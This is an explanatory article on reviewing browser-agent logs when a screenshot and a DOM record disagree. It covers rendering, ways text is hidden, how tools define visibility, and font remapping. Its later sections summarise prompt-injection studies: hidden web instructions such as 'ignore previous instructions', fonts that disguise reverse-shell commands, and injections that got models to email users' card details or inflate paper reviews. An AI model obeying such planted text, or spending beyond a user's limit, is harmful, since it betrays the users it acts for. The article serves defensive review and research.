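# Deciding which record to trust when the screenshot and the DOM of an agent's step disagree

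## What the two records of an agent step contain

A browser agent is an AI model connected to a web browser by software that lets the model open pages, click and type on someone's behalf. At each step, the software sends the model a view of the current page, the model chooses an action, and the software carries it out. Many developers log each step so that somebody can check the work afterwards. The log can hold both a screenshot of the page (the pixel record) and a text copy of the page's elements and their contents (the structured record). The two records usually match.

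Suppose a resident tells an agent to renew a garden-waste subscription with the local council only if it costs £50 or less, and the agent renews it. A reviewer later opens the log at the step where the agent clicked "Renew". The screenshot shows a price of £52, but the structured record shows £45. The agent broke its instruction only if the price was £52. The reviewer needs to determine whether the agent misread the price or received a different price from the one in the screenshot.

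Conflicts like this occur on ordinary websites. *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a crawler found 225 elements on 38 unedited live sites whose value in the page's structure disagreed with the value on screen. Some were tickers, clocks and counters that changed within seconds of the structure being copied. Because the crawler was looking for mismatches, the count doesn't show how often they occur in everyday browsing. The closest figure comes from a collection of Android screens that the paper cites, where human annotators found no valid visual counterpart for 10.6% of the entries in the structure, and 37.4% of screens had at least one such entry. The rate for web pages could be quite different.

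### From HTML to pixels

The DOM and the screenshot come from different points in rendering, the process by which a browser turns a page's code into pixels. Harrelson's *RenderingNG architecture* divides Chrome's rendering process into twelve stages, but fewer are enough to follow a price through it.

The website sends HTML, which is text with tags around it. The browser parses this into the DOM (document object model), a tree of the page's elements and text that scripts can change at any time. In the DOM, the price is a string of characters inside an element. The style stage applies the site's CSS, its rules for appearance, to produce computed styles: the final font, colour and visibility of each element. Layout works out sizes and positions, and paint writes a list of drawing instructions. A second thread, the compositor, then splits the drawing into layers. The browser turns the layers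 into tiles of pixels, combines them with any embedded pages and its own toolbar, and draws the result. During this process, the font supplies a glyph, or shape, for each character, and the screen shows those shapes.

These stages are not always synchronized. The compositor can scroll a page without repeating layout or paint, and it keeps displaying old content while the main thread prepares the new content. After a script changes a price in the DOM, the screen may therefore show the old price for a moment.

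| Record | Where in rendering | What it has | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOM saved as HTML | Any time after parsing | Text and attributes, whether drawn or not | Computed styles, positions, glyphs, canvas drawings |
| Accessibility tree | After style and layout | Roles, names and states of elements | Most styling, icons without a name, often what covers what |
| DOM snapshot with styles and positions | After layout | Text, selected styles, boxes, optionally the order of painting | Glyph shapes, pixels |
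| Screenshot | After drawing | Glyphs, colours, images, canvas drawings | The underlying characters, covered text, normally everything outside the viewport |

The viewport is the part of the page that fits in the window at a given moment. The DOM is not limited to the viewport, and it is also ready earlier than a screenshot. Schiepanski and Piël (2025), in *Beyond Pixels*, count this earlier availability as an advantage for agents, because software can copy the DOM without waiting for the initial rendering that a screenshot needs. The two records may therefore capture the page at different moments, which gives a reviewer reason to check their timestamps.

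Browsers build the accessibility tree from the DOM for screen readers, and many agents now read it too. It reduces the page to roles ("button", "heading"), names and states ("required", "focused"). In an example from Vardanyan's *Building Browser Agents* (2025), a single form field takes more than 100 lines of HTML but only two entries in the tree. Chromium queues changes to the DOM and layout before sending updates to a cached copy of the tree in a separate process, so a tool that reads the cached copy could in principle get a tree slightly older than the DOM.

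The fullest structured record in the table comes from a command in Chrome's developer tools. It returns the DOM together with layout boxes, the position of each run of text, and scroll offsets (Chromium, 2017). It includes only the computed styles that the developer listed in the request, so a snapshot without colours can't be used to detect white text on a white background. Positions are relative to the whole document and ignore scrolling, so checking whether a price was in the viewport requires both its box and the scroll offset. Seckler, in *Add DOMSnapshot domain for dom+layout+style snapshots*, put everything into one command to avoid inconsistencies between the trees, but the screenshot is still captured separately.

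### The page, the screen, the input and the person

"What was the price on the page?" can mean four different things, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

A structured record copies part of the page's state, which is everything the browser holds in memory for the page at that moment: the DOM, the styles, the script variables, and the contents of any canvas. A screenshot copies, imperfectly, the frame the browser last drew on the screen.

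Whether an agent misread something has to be judged against the agent input, which is the exact image and text that the software sent to the model at that step, after filtering, cutting and resizing. *Navigation Alone Is Not Enough* (2026) observes that an agent can act only on information present in its representation of the interface. Either stored record may differ from that representation. For example, a developer may save the full DOM for debugging and never send it to the model. The input can also include earlier steps. In the default set-up of *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026), which tests agents across phones, desktops and the web, the model gets a history of the three most recent steps along with the current view. A price that decided the agent's choice could therefore have come from a page it had already left.

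Last, the question can mean what a person at that screen would have perceived. Zhang and colleagues sensibly define the correct answer in their tests as the value a human sees on screen, but people do not read screens perfectly either. Two annotators who labelled the test items from screenshots alone agreed on 88% of them. People also see changes that a still image can't show. Vardanyan points to loading indicators and animations, which humans track effortlessly but an agent working from occasional snapshots can miss. A resident who watched one price replace another would know the price had just changed, whichever frame the log kept.

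### What the software removes on the way to the model

Raw DOMs are too big to send whole. Schiepanski and Piël report that some exceed a megabyte, which they estimate is on the order of a million tokens, the units of text that models process. Most agents therefore use a serializer, code that turns the DOM tree into a shorter text. Schiepanski and Piël's serializer merges nested containers, converts formatted content into a plainer notation, drops attributes that score low for usefulness, and deletes the least relevant sentences from each block of text. At a setting of one half, it reduces five sentences to three. It keeps buttons and other controls. On the council's page, such a serializer could delete the sentence with the price and keep the button that spends the money.

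Other tools leave out different elements. By default, earlier releases of Browser Use, an open-source library for building agents, removed elements that lay behind others. Kulikowski and More, in *Build agent-friendly websites*, warn site owners that an agent's visual analysis may discard an element under an overlay, even a transparent one, and may filter out controls no larger than 8 square pixels. Playwright's *Vision Mode* describes a gear icon that is clearly visible in the screenshot but missing from the text because it has no accessible name.

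The model can also make the choice. Anthropic's *Browser use tool* lets Claude, the company's model, request a page's accessibility tree in several versions. The default returns every visible element, a second setting returns only the visible interactive ones, and a third adds elements outside the viewport. A price in an ordinary paragraph is not interactive, so under the second setting the model would get the "Renew" button but not the price. The developer's code is supposed to stop at 50,000 characters and note the cut in the text. Anthropic describes these conventions to the model, but its servers do not enforce them. The developer's code reads the page, so two products built on the same tool can deliver different text from the same page.

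A screenshot can be scaled down before it reaches the model, so a price that is legible in the stored file can be blurred in the version the model received. According to Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes*, a 1920×1080 screenshot is resized to 1456×819 for Claude models on the standard tier, then padded with blank space on the right and bottom edges to the next multiple of 28 pixels. Digits 16 pixels tall become about 12 pixels tall. The loss is greater with very high-resolution displays. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) gives the example of a 16-pixel checkbox on a 3840×2160 screen, which becomes roughly 5 pixels wide at 1280×720.

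Whether the provider or the developer's code shrinks an image depends on how it is sent. Anthropic resizes ordinary images automatically unless the developer asks for an error instead. It rejects oversized screenshots from its browser and computer tools, so the developer's code must resize them first. OpenAI advises developers to send screenshots at "original" detail to preserve resolution. A log may hold the file from before or after resizing, and its pixel dimensions are a quick first check of which one it is.

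### Text, image or both

*Mind the Web* (Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) sorts agents by whether they perceive a page through its structure, through screenshots (sometimes with OCR, software that reads text from an image), or through a mixture of the two. The same pair of stored records means something different for each kind of agent.

A text-only agent gets no picture. Playwright, a browser-automation tool, works this way by default when it serves a model, and Playwright's *Snapshots* shows the format, a list of elements with reference codes that the model uses for clicking. For the subscription page, the input log might hold this:

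```
- heading "Garden waste subscription" [level=1] [ref=e3]
- text: Annual price £45
- button "Renew" [ref=e9]
```

If those lines are the whole input, the agent received £45, not the £52 in the screenshot, and stayed within its limit. Such an agent misses anything the page shows only as a picture. Shapira and colleagues give images and advertisements as examples.

For an image-only agent, the log would hold the resident's instruction and a screenshot, perhaps at 1456×819, showing £52. The £45 in the stored DOM couldn't explain an error, since the model never received it, and the reviewer would want to check whether the digits were readable at that size. Shen and colleagues used only screenshots in their main experiments because every platform can supply them, whereas accessibility trees can be incomplete or absent. They describe screenshot-only input as the recent trend among agents that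 operate whole computers.

Agents that take both are common on the web. Kulikowski and More describe modern agents as drawing a list of controls from the DOM and accessibility tree and checking it against the rendered page. In the subscription case, the log could hold a tree with £45 and a screenshot with £52, both sent to the model, and the reviewer would then also have to work out which one the model followed. The log could also hold only the tree. Anthropic advises reading the tree before taking a screenshot, since the text often uses fewer tokens, so an agent able to use both may well have clicked "Renew" based on the text alone.

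A product's agent type is not always fixed. Earlier releases of Browser Use had a setting that determined whether the same agent received screenshots always, never, or only when the model requested one. Some newer agents don't fit any of the types. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI recommends letting the model write short programs that operate the browser, and the model then receives whatever text or images the program returns. Agents built on version 1.0 of Browser Use also write Python code at each step and read its output. Such an agent might receive only a line reading "45" as its information about the price, fetched from an element the program selected, without any heading or button around it.

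The reviewer of the garden-waste renewal therefore needs the input log as well as the two stored records. The log can establish which price the model received, but it leaves open why the page had two. Any of these five causes would produce a £52 screenshot and a £45 DOM:

- A hidden old price: last year's £45 is still in the DOM, and the page does not display it.
- A remapped font: the characters in the DOM are a 4 and a 5, and the site's font draws them as a 5 and a 2.
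- Canvas drawing: a script painted £52 directly as pixels, and the DOM holds only an older or alternative text.
- Reordered layout: both prices are in the DOM, and the styles arrange them on screen so that a different one sits beside the "Renew" button.
- A late price change: the price went from £45 to £52 after the software copied the DOM and before it took the screenshot.

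## Text in the page that the screen does not show

One line of CSS can hide text, such as last year's figure of £45, from the screen while leaving it in the DOM. Developers have at least ten ways to hide text, which act at different stages of rendering. The stage determines which stored records still contain the text, and so whether the agent could have received it.

### Where the text drops out

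Browsers keep HTML comments and page metadata in the DOM but don't display them. They normally show an image's alternative text only when the image fails to load. HTTP headers, which a server sends before the page, don't enter the DOM.

At the style stage, `display: none` prevents an element from getting a box, so its text has no size or position and the rest of the page is laid out as if the element were absent. The newer `content-visibility` property can have a similar effect on an element's contents. According to W3C's *CSS Containment Module Level 2*, it lets browsers skip layout and painting for off-screen content, so it is usually used to speed up rendering.

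Text with `visibility: hidden` still takes up space in the layout, but the browser doesn't paint it. An element inside the hidden one can override this with `visibility: visible`, so checking only the outer element can give the wrong answer.

Other methods hide text through the way it is painted. Text with `opacity: 0` is fully transparent. The browser renders white text on a white background normally, but the pixels match their surroundings. Text one pixel high appears as a smudge at most.

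Position and stacking can also remove text from view. An element with `overflow: hidden` cuts off whatever doesn't fit inside it. A large negative offset pushes text past the left edge of the page, where a person can't scroll to it. A banner or dialog can cover text that the browser has already painted. Text below the viewport is also missing from an ordinary screenshot, though a person can scroll down to it.

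The DOM keeps the text in all of these cases, but the accessibility tree does not always include it. Chromium's *Offscreen, Invisible and Size* defines a node as "invisible" if CSS explicitly hides it or one of its ancestors, and as "offscreen" if an ancestor clips it completely or it has scrolled out of view. Chromium leaves some invisible nodes out of the tree.

| Method | DOM | Chromium's accessibility tree | Plain text extract that ignores CSS |
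|---|---|---|---|
| HTML comment | Present, as a comment | Absent | Absent |
| `display: none` or `visibility: hidden` | Present | Absent, or labelled invisible | Present |
| `opacity: 0` | Present | Absent, or labelled invisible | Present |
| Background-coloured or tiny text | Present | Present, usually with no label | Present |
| Clipped or pushed off the page | Present | Labelled offscreen | Present |
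| Covered by another element | Present | Present, with no label | Present |
| Below the viewport | Present | Labelled offscreen | Present |

These labels help an agent only if its software passes them on to the model.

*Hidden prompts in web content* (Saxton, 2026) describes a test of the last column that resembles the garden-waste case. Saxton published a fake council page about bin collections, with an annual subscription of £52, and planted six instructions to AI assistants in it. One told the assistant to say that the subscription was free. The text extractor kept the page's text nodes and ignored its CSS, so the model received four of the instructions as ordinary page text. One of these was in plain view, and the other three were in a `display: none` block, in white text and in a one-pixel element. The model did not receive the two in an HTML comment and an image's alternative text.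 In each of three set-ups, it answered £52 and reported the four instructions as untrusted. The test used one page and one person's home system, so it is better evidence about extractors than about models.

Saxton had also marked the one-pixel element as hidden from screen readers, which takes it out of the accessibility tree. An agent reading the tree would have missed the element's text, which was included in the extract.

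Text extraction methods differ in which hidden text they include. A browser's `innerText` property takes styles into account, so on a rendered page it drops text with `display: none` or `visibility: hidden`, but it keeps transparent text and white-on-white text. A log entry called "page text" is therefore hard to interpret unless the reviewer knows which method produced it.

### Ordinary reasons for hiding text

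Closed menus are a common reason for text to be in the DOM but not on the screen. *Interacting with Elements*, part of the manual for the website-testing tool Cypress, explains that many interface libraries close a panel by setting its maximum height to zero and cutting off the overflow. The items inside stay in the DOM and keep their own dimensions. If the council's page has a closed panel headed "Previous prices", the £45 could correctly be inside it.

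Developers also write text for people who use screen readers. Some pages, for example, have buttons that only those users can find (Chromium). Another example is the skip link, which lets keyboard users jump past a site's menu. Many sites hide it until someone tabs to it. WebAIM (2025), an accessibility organisation, ran automated tests on the home pages of a million popular sites and found skip links on 13.7% of them. About one in ten of those links was broken, in some cases because the site had hidden it so well that nobody could use it.

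The council might have changed the visible price without updating a screen-reader label that reads "Annual price £45". An agent reading the accessibility tree would then have received the same wrong price as a blind resident. "What a person would have seen" is a less definite standard here because it depends on how the person uses the page.

The attribute `aria-hidden="true"`, which WebAIM found an average of 18 times per home page, removes content from the accessibility tree without changing its appearance. Closed panels often carry it, but so do visible decorative icons, so a reviewer can't take it as proof that text was missing from the screen.

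### Hidden instructions on the open web

Some hidden text is meant for machines. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, looked for prompt injections, meaning text placed in content an AI system reads in order to change what the system does. They searched about half of an October 2025 crawl of the public web, 1.2 billion URLs on 24.8 million hosts, for 3,963 phrases like "ignore previous instructions". They added matches from two services that scan internet-facing servers, for a total of 31,206. Many came from tutorials and articles about prompt injection. Two reviewers filtered these out, judging some matches in groups, and confirmed 15,387 injections. They accepted every match in an HTTP header without further review, reasonably, because such phrases have no normal use there.

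Fifty-four templates accounted for 95% of the injections, and the most common one was an instruction for the model to return random numbers. Many of the injections came from site owners trying to keep AI crawlers away from their content.

About 70% of the injections (10,779) were in places that browsers never display. Of these, 7,887 were in HTTP headers, so they would appear in neither the DOM nor the screenshot and couldn't explain a conflict between the two. Most of the rest were in comments, metadata and data blocks for search engines.

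The remaining 4,608 injections were in ordinary HTML elements. In January 2026, the researchers opened those pages in an automated Chrome browser, waited 30 seconds, located each injection, and tested for ten hiding methods. They classed 2,703 injections as hidden and 236 as visible. In 1,583 cases the text was no longer there, and in 86 they couldn't load the page. Of the injections they could still find, 92% failed at least one visibility test.

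Those tests vary in how much they establish:

| Method | Test used by Khodayari and colleagues | Injections | Could a person still read the text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and contrast | Contrast ratio below 4.5 | 2,397 | Often |
| Covering | Another element at the same point | 1,860 | If the cover is transparent or partial |
| Outside the viewport | Position compared with viewport | 1,802 | Usually, by scrolling |
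| Tiny type | Font size of 1 pixel or less | 1,358 | No |
| Tiny element | Width or height of 1 pixel or less | 851 | If the text spills out of its box |
| Display and visibility | `display: none`, `visibility: hidden` | 281 | No |
| Clipping | CSS clipping properties | 108 | If the clip leaves the text uncut |
| Stacking | Negative stacking position | 29 | If nothing opaque is in front |
| Opacity | `opacity: 0` | 20 | No |
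| Off-screen position | Large negative offset | 20 | No |

The counts total 8,726, more than three per hidden injection, because sites combine methods. The most common combination was small type, low contrast and a covering element.

The contrast test is the weakest of the large categories. Its threshold comes from accessibility guidelines, which use it to mark text as too hard to read for some people. W3C's *Technique G18* sets out the calculation. Divide each of a colour's red, green and blue values by 255 to get a number *c* between 0 and 1. If *c* is above 0.04045, convert it to ((*c* + 0.055) / 1.055)^2.4; otherwise divide it by 12.92. The colour's relative luminance, roughly how bright it looks, is then:

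L = 0.2126 × R + 0.7152 × G + 0.0722 × B

The contrast ratio compares the lighter colour (L1) with the darker one (L2):

contrast = (L1 + 0.05) / (L2 + 0.05)

Suppose the council prints the old £45 in mid-grey, #777777, on a white background. Each channel is 119/255, or 0.467, which converts to 0.1845. The three weights add up to 1, so the grey's luminance is also 0.1845. White has a luminance of 1, so the contrast is 1.05 / 0.2345 = 4.48. This is just below 4.5, so the study's test would class the price as hidden, although most people could read it easily. White text on white has a contrast of exactly 1, and text one shade off white (#FEFEFE) has a contrast of 1.01. A reviewer checking for invisible text should therefore look for values close to 1.

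Text with a contrast ratio below 4.5:1 is also so common that a reviewer who treated all of it as hidden would flag most home pages. WebAIM found some on 79.1% of home pages in 2025, with an average of 29.6 instances per page. Agiledrop's *Web accessibility just got worse, a year into EAA enforcement* gives 83.9% for the 2026 survey. Common Crawl's *Measuring Web Accessibility from Crawl Archives* (2026) read colours from archived HTML instead of rendering the pages, and found that four in ten colour pairings on 240 top domains missed the accessibility thresholds.

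The viewport test has a similar problem. It catches any text that was outside the window when the page loaded, including ordinary paragraphs further down. Those paragraphs may also inflate the count of covered text. Khodayari and colleagues tested for covering with `elementFromPoint()`, a browser function that returns the topmost element at a given point. Cypress warns that the function returns nothing for a point outside the viewport. Code that takes an empty result to mean that another element is on top will count the same paragraph as both outside the viewport and covered.

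At least 1,358 of the injections were hidden from people, because nobody can read one-pixel type. The true number is probably between 1,358 and 2,703.

The study also measured how often models followed the injected instructions. The researchers took 100 different injections and asked 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them, supplying each page in four forms, for a total of 5,200 runs. Models followed the injection in 3.9% of runs with plain text, 1.1% with HTML, 1.1% with a structured snapshot of the rendered page, and 0.2% with the raw server response. The researchers attribute the higher rate for plain text to the loss of tags and styles that would show the text was hidden. Part of the difference arose because HTML and raw responses were too long for some models, and 20.3% of HTML runs and 25.8% of raw-response runs ended in errors. Only 3.5% of snapshot runs failed, so the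 snapshot is a fairer comparison with plain text, and models still followed the injection less often with it. The task was only to summarise, so the figures don't show how often an agent would have clicked or paid for something.

### How much hidden text is addressed to AI

Khodayari and colleagues started from phrases aimed at AI, so their data can't show what share of all hidden text is aimed at AI. Knowing that share would help a reviewer judge whether a hidden £45 was meant for an AI.

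For *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026), Nakibly and Babo collected 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments from GitHub and extracted the text that GitHub doesn't display. After they removed markers left by known bots, 4,902,477 items, or 3.4%, still contained hidden text. Most of it was notes to human editors, disabled text, and markers for other software.

Two rounds of screening by language models reduced this to 13,141 items. In 7,890 of them, all the hidden text came from a project's own template, which GitHub copies into each new issue or pull request. The researchers checked the remaining 5,251 by hand and confirmed that 2,281 addressed an AI, or about one in every 2,150 items with hidden text. Two-thirds of the 2,281 came from projects coordinating their own agents, and 43 were attacks on someone else's agents.

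These figures cover only HTML comments, because the detector extracted nothing else from issues, pull requests and comments. The study separately scanned two million README files, the introductory pages of code projects, for text hidden with CSS. It found 35,219 hidden regions in 14,275 projects, but the hidden text addressed an AI in only one project. GitHub removes this styling on its own site, so the text stays hidden only on other sites that display the same file.

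The rate may be higher on a council website than on GitHub, and the screening models may have missed some cases. But even if the rate were a hundred times higher on ordinary websites, fewer than one in twenty hidden texts would address an AI. The £45 is therefore much more likely to be a leftover price or part of a closed panel than an attack. Somebody could still have planted a false low price to get agents to renew, and a search for instructions would miss it because a price on its own contains none.

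### What browser tools count as visible

Agent software often uses the browser tool's visibility check to decide which text to send, and some logs store the result as a yes-or-no flag. Browser tools define "visible" quite differently.

Playwright's *Auto-waiting* counts an element as visible if its bounding box, the rectangle it occupies, isn't empty and its style isn't `visibility: hidden`, so elements with `opacity: 0` count as visible. Puppeteer, another browser-automation library, has nearly the same rule. Its *ElementHandle.isVisible() method* requires an element to have computed styles, a non-empty box, and a `visibility` value other than `hidden` or `collapse`.

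Cypress changed its definition of visibility in version 16. It now uses the browser's built-in `checkVisibility()` function and also treats an element with zero width or height as hidden. Older versions also treated an element as hidden if an ancestor clipped it, if it had scrolled out of view in its container, or if it was fixed to the window and something else covered it. Version 16 deliberately ignores these conditions. The same page can therefore get different visibility flags before and after an update, so the log should record the Cypress version.

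`checkVisibility()` doesn't check for everything that can hide an element. According to pub.dev's *checkVisibility method*, it returns false by default only when an element has no box or `content-visibility` stops the browser from rendering it. Developers have to request the checks for opacity and `visibility: hidden`. In a 2022 discussion of the specification, Arhar pointed out that the function ignores size. Atkins (2022) defended this because a 0×0 element can still have an outline or shadow on the screen.

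`checkVisibility()` can report hidden text as visible and visible text as hidden. It doesn't detect text that a developer made transparent with `filter` instead of `opacity`, and the CSS Working Group's *checkVisibility and filter:opacity(0)* records a decision to leave it that way. It also returns false for an element with `display: contents`, which has no box of its own although its text appears normally. The group reviewed and kept that behaviour in *What does element.checkVisibility() return for display*. If the council's £52 were directly inside such an element, the function would report it as not visible even though a resident could see it.

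The strictest test is version 2 of Intersection Observer, a browser feature that notifies a page when an element comes into view. web.dev's *Trust is good, observation is best* says it is meant to stop fraud in which a site places a transparent advert over something people want to click. A "visible" result guarantees that nothing covers the element and that no visual effect alters it. A "not visible" result does not prove that the element is hidden, because an opacity of 0.99 or a colour filter too slight to notice is enough to produce it. MDN's *IntersectionObserver* describes the feature as experimental and notes that some widely used browsers lack it.

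Suppose the council's page contains "£45" in one of six places. Going by their documented rules, the tools would report:

| Where "£45" is | Playwright | Puppeteer | Cypress 16 | Chromium accessibility label | Intersection Observer v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `display: none` | Not visible | Not visible | Hidden | Invisible | Not guaranteed |
| `opacity: 0` | Visible | Visible | Hidden, but clickable | Invisible | Not guaranteed |
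| White on white | Visible | Visible | Visible | None | Guaranteed visible |
| In a closed panel | Visible | Visible | Visible | Offscreen | Not guaranteed |
| Under an opaque banner | Visible | Visible | Visible | None | Not guaranteed |
| Below the viewport | Visible | Visible | Visible | Offscreen | Not guaranteed |

A person looking at the screen at that moment would not see £45 in any of the six cases. All the tools handle `display: none` correctly, but none recognises that the white text is invisible. Even Intersection Observer treats the white price as guaranteed to be visible, because its conditions cover opacity, filters, distortion and overlap by other content, but not colour.

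The tools' purposes help explain these definitions. Playwright, Puppeteer and Cypress automate clicks and typing, so they mostly need to check whether an element has an area to click. Just before it clicks, Playwright separately checks whether something covers the element, and Cypress scrolls the element into view first. Chromium's labels serve several kinds of assistive software. A tool that reads selected text aloud should skip anything off the screen, whereas a screen reader needs the whole page. None of these definitions was meant to show what a person had seen, so a "visible" flag in an agent's log is weak evidence that the price was on the screen.

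Adding a test for covered text helps, and Cypress publishes code for one. It looks up which element is on top at the centre of the element being tested. This catches a dialog that fills the window but misses a small label that covers only the digits at one end of a line. The lookup also returns the element that would receive a click, which isn't always the one a person sees, so it counts a transparent overlay that catches clicks as a cover and misses an opaque one that lets clicks through.

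None of the tools detects text that the browser has shortened with an ellipsis. The DOM may hold "Annual price £45, rising to £52 in April" while the screen shows only "Annual price £45…". Cypress suggests detecting the shortening by comparing the width of the element's full content with the width of its visible area.

### Repeating the test from saved data

All of these tests need a live page, and a reviewer usually has only files. A log with the right fields can make up for much of that. The Chrome snapshot command introduced earlier can save most of what a reviewer needs, although the developer has to request many of the fields at the time of capture. In the command's definition, Chromium lists these:

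- **Layout entries.** The snapshot has a layout entry only for elements and text that have a place in the browser's layout. If £45 is in the DOM table but has no layout entry, the browser gave it no box, and `display: none` is the likely reason.
- **Computed styles.** The useful ones to request are `visibility`, `opacity`, `color`, `font-size`, `filter`, `overflow` and the clipping properties.
- **Paint order.** Each layout entry can carry a number for its place in the order of painting. A box that overlaps the price and has a higher number may cover it.
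- **Blended background colour.** This combines the background colours of all the elements that overlap the text. With the text's own colour, it gives the reviewer both values for the contrast formula.
- **Text opacity.** This is the final opacity of the text once the browser has taken overlapping elements into account, so it can reveal a price that is transparent because of its container.
- **Scroll and client rectangles.** These give the full and visible sizes of an element, which is enough to repeat the test for shortened text.

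Blended background and text opacity are experimental, and Chrome leaves them out by default. A reviewer can't recover them from HTML alone if the site's stylesheets have since changed or disappeared.

Paint order shows which box was painted later but not whether it was opaque, so the reviewer also needs that box's background and opacity. The blended background accounts for colours but not images, so it won't give the right contrast for a price printed over a photograph. In both cases, the stored screenshot is the best check if it was taken at the same moment as the DOM record.

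In the garden-waste case, the reviewer would look up £45 in the snapshot. If it has no layout entry, or has one with white text on a white blended background, the page was hiding the old price and both records are accurate. If £45 has normal contrast, nothing painted over it, and a box exactly where the screenshot shows £52, hidden text can't explain the disagreement.

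## Characters drawn as other characters

If nothing on the council's page hides or covers the £45, the page's font may be drawing those digits as £52.

A computer stores text as character codes. Unicode, the international standard for text, gives each character its own code, such as U+0034 for the digit 4. The font, not the code, determines what the character looks like. The font's character map gives a glyph number for each code, and the browser draws the outline stored under that number.

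Microsoft's specification for OpenType, a widely used font format, describes several ways to store the map. The standard one for common characters groups the codes into ranges and gives each range an offset. In the simplest case:

glyph number = character code + offset

In the specification's example, codes 30 to 90 have an offset of −18, so code 30 maps to glyph 12. A code with no glyph in the font should map to glyph 0, a special shape for a missing character.

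The map contains only numbers, and glyph 12 can have any shape. Suppose the council's font is normal except for two digits:

| Character in the DOM | Code | Shape in an ordinary font | Shape in the council's font |
|---|---|---|---|
| £ | U+00A3 | £ | £ |
| 4 | U+0034 | 4 | 5 |
| 5 | U+0035 | 5 | 2 |

The screen then shows £52, while the DOM and the text that tools extract from it contain £45. The price correctly passes every CSS visibility test, because the text is visible. A resident who copied the price and pasted it into an email in another font would see £45.

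The font would change every 4 and 5 in any text that used it, so a collection date stored as 25 April would appear as 22 April. A reviewer can check both records against a number that is easy to confirm, such as the council's phone number. If that number is wrong on the screen, the font is altering ordinary text. If it is wrong in the DOM, the site has probably changed its stored digits to suit the font. If it is right in both, the site may be using the font for the price alone.

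### Sites that remap their own text

Some live websites store digits as rarely used codes that only the site's own font draws as digits. *WebFovea* (Han, 2026) describes an agent that encountered such sites in a contest for finding information on the live web, where it came second. On one site, these codes made up 3.5% of a line, but they were the value the agent needed. The agent works mainly from screenshots and can read nearby DOM text to verify a value. When it does, its software replaces each such character with a question mark and reports the number of replacements, to signal to the model that the text is incomplete.

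Some fonts remap text to keep AI companies from collecting it. ShieldFont shows readable text on the screen while the HTML contains different words (Darth Sahara, 2026, *Новый шрифт показывает людям нормальный текст*). TechSpot's *This free font can trick AI scrapers into swallowing gibberish* (2026) attributes it to a Brazilian design studio and a Danish type foundry. Sans AI, from RMIT University in Melbourne, looks like the typewriter font Courier but yields nonsense when software extracts the text (Foley, 2026, *This free anti-AI font was designed to fool the bots*).

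These fonts also affect people who use screen readers. In The Inclusive Lens' *Sans AI reads fine to AI* (2026), a blind writer opened a one-page Sans AI document in three programs, and Apple's screen reader found no text in any of them. Claude's text extraction also returned nothing, but the model then read all nine paragraphs from an image of the page. On a council page built this way, a blind resident might not get the price that a sighted resident and an image-reading agent would.

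### What AI models did with remapped text

The security company LayerX tested AI assistants on a remapped page in December 2025. It published the results in March 2026, and Malwarebytes' *Researchers found font-rendering trick to hide malicious commands* (2026) covered them that month. On screen, the page invited fans of a video game to find an "easter egg", a hidden extra, by following some steps. The steps would have opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets an attacker run commands on the victim's computer. The HTML contained fan fiction, which CSS hid from view, and apparent gibberish, which the font drew as the instructions.

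LayerX asked eleven assistants whether the page was safe: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Dia, Fellou, Gemini, Genspark, Grok, Leo, Perplexity and Sigma. All of them wrongly told the user that it was not a security concern. They had read the HTML without rendering the page, so they never received the instructions in readable form, and so the test can't show how an agent with a screenshot would have answered.

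LayerX lists replies from seven vendors. Microsoft accepted the report and, according to LayerX, was the only one to fix the problem fully. Google first gave the report high priority but closed it in January 2026, saying the attack relied too much on social engineering (tricking a person into doing something harmful). Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and the maker of Dia ruled it outside the scope of their programmes for reporting security flaws. Perplexity also cited social engineering, and called the problem a known limitation of language models.

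That argument is reasonable for LayerX's page, where a person had to run the commands, but it is weaker for an agent that acts by itself. A text-only agent that read £45 on the page would spend the resident's money without anyone tricking the resident.

Xiong, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Prompts, Visible Threats*, tested the reverse arrangement, with harmless text on the screen and harmful text in the character codes. They put prompt injections into web pages and PDFs to make models from OpenAI and Anthropic pass on a corporate slogan or a political view. With web pages, the models passed on the slogans in 47% of trials and the political views in 20%. With PDFs, the rates were 70% and 63%.

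In a second experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could send email from a user's Gmail account, and the injection was an instruction to email an attacker personal details from earlier in the chat. In 60 trials per condition, direct commands obtained names in half the trials and credit card numbers in none, while requests disguised as routine obtained card numbers in 30%. The researchers also ran their fonts through 60 antivirus programs, and none flagged them.

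If a model receives only extracted text, its input is the same whether or not the font displays the characters correctly. The success rates therefore mostly measure how readily these older models followed planted instructions. The font kept people from noticing those instructions.

Newer models differ widely in how they respond. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) had 12 models review 898 scientific papers with and without an added line. The line looked like a copyright notice, but its character codes spelled out an instruction to give only a positive review. Among papers that a model had first scored below 8 out of 10, the line raised the scores of 76% with Gemini 3 Flash and 9.5% with GPT-5.4.

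Resistance to injections wouldn't necessarily help with the garden-waste price, because £45 looks like any other price.

### Gibberish and plausible text

Contract files that Tritium, a developer of legal software, described in May 2026 show why this matters. For Tritium's *Noroboto*, the company and a group of lawyers made three versions of a contract whose printed text differed from its extracted text:

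| Version | What a person reads | What software extracts | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully scrambled | An ordinary contract | Meaningless codes | The strongest models with tools rendered the file and read it with OCR |
| Partly scrambled | A contract whose confidentiality duties extend to "successors and assigns" | The contract with that term scrambled | Some services, especially cheap ones, answered wrongly about the Word file |
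| Replaced | Maryland law governs | Delaware law governs | Every service tested gave Delaware for the Word file, and most did for the PDF |

Some free services did worse on the fully scrambled version and made up its contents. One suggested that "Google, Inc." was a party to the contract.

Tritium suggests that agents skip rendering and OCR when the extracted text is readable because those steps take more work than extraction. This is a guess, and Tritium gives no trial counts, but it fits the results. It also fits Claude's handling of the Sans AI document, where the model turned to the image after extraction had returned nothing.

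The council's £45 is like the replaced version. It is a valid price in a valid sentence, so an agent that can take screenshots would have no obvious reason to take one. A reviewer who searches the DOM for strange characters wouldn't find any.

### PDFs and spreadsheets

An agent might instead take the price from a PDF on the council's site, such as a list of charges. A browser draws a web page from the same character codes that software extracts. But a PDF can have a second map that supplies text for searching, copying and screen readers, and the format doesn't require this text to match the glyphs on the page.

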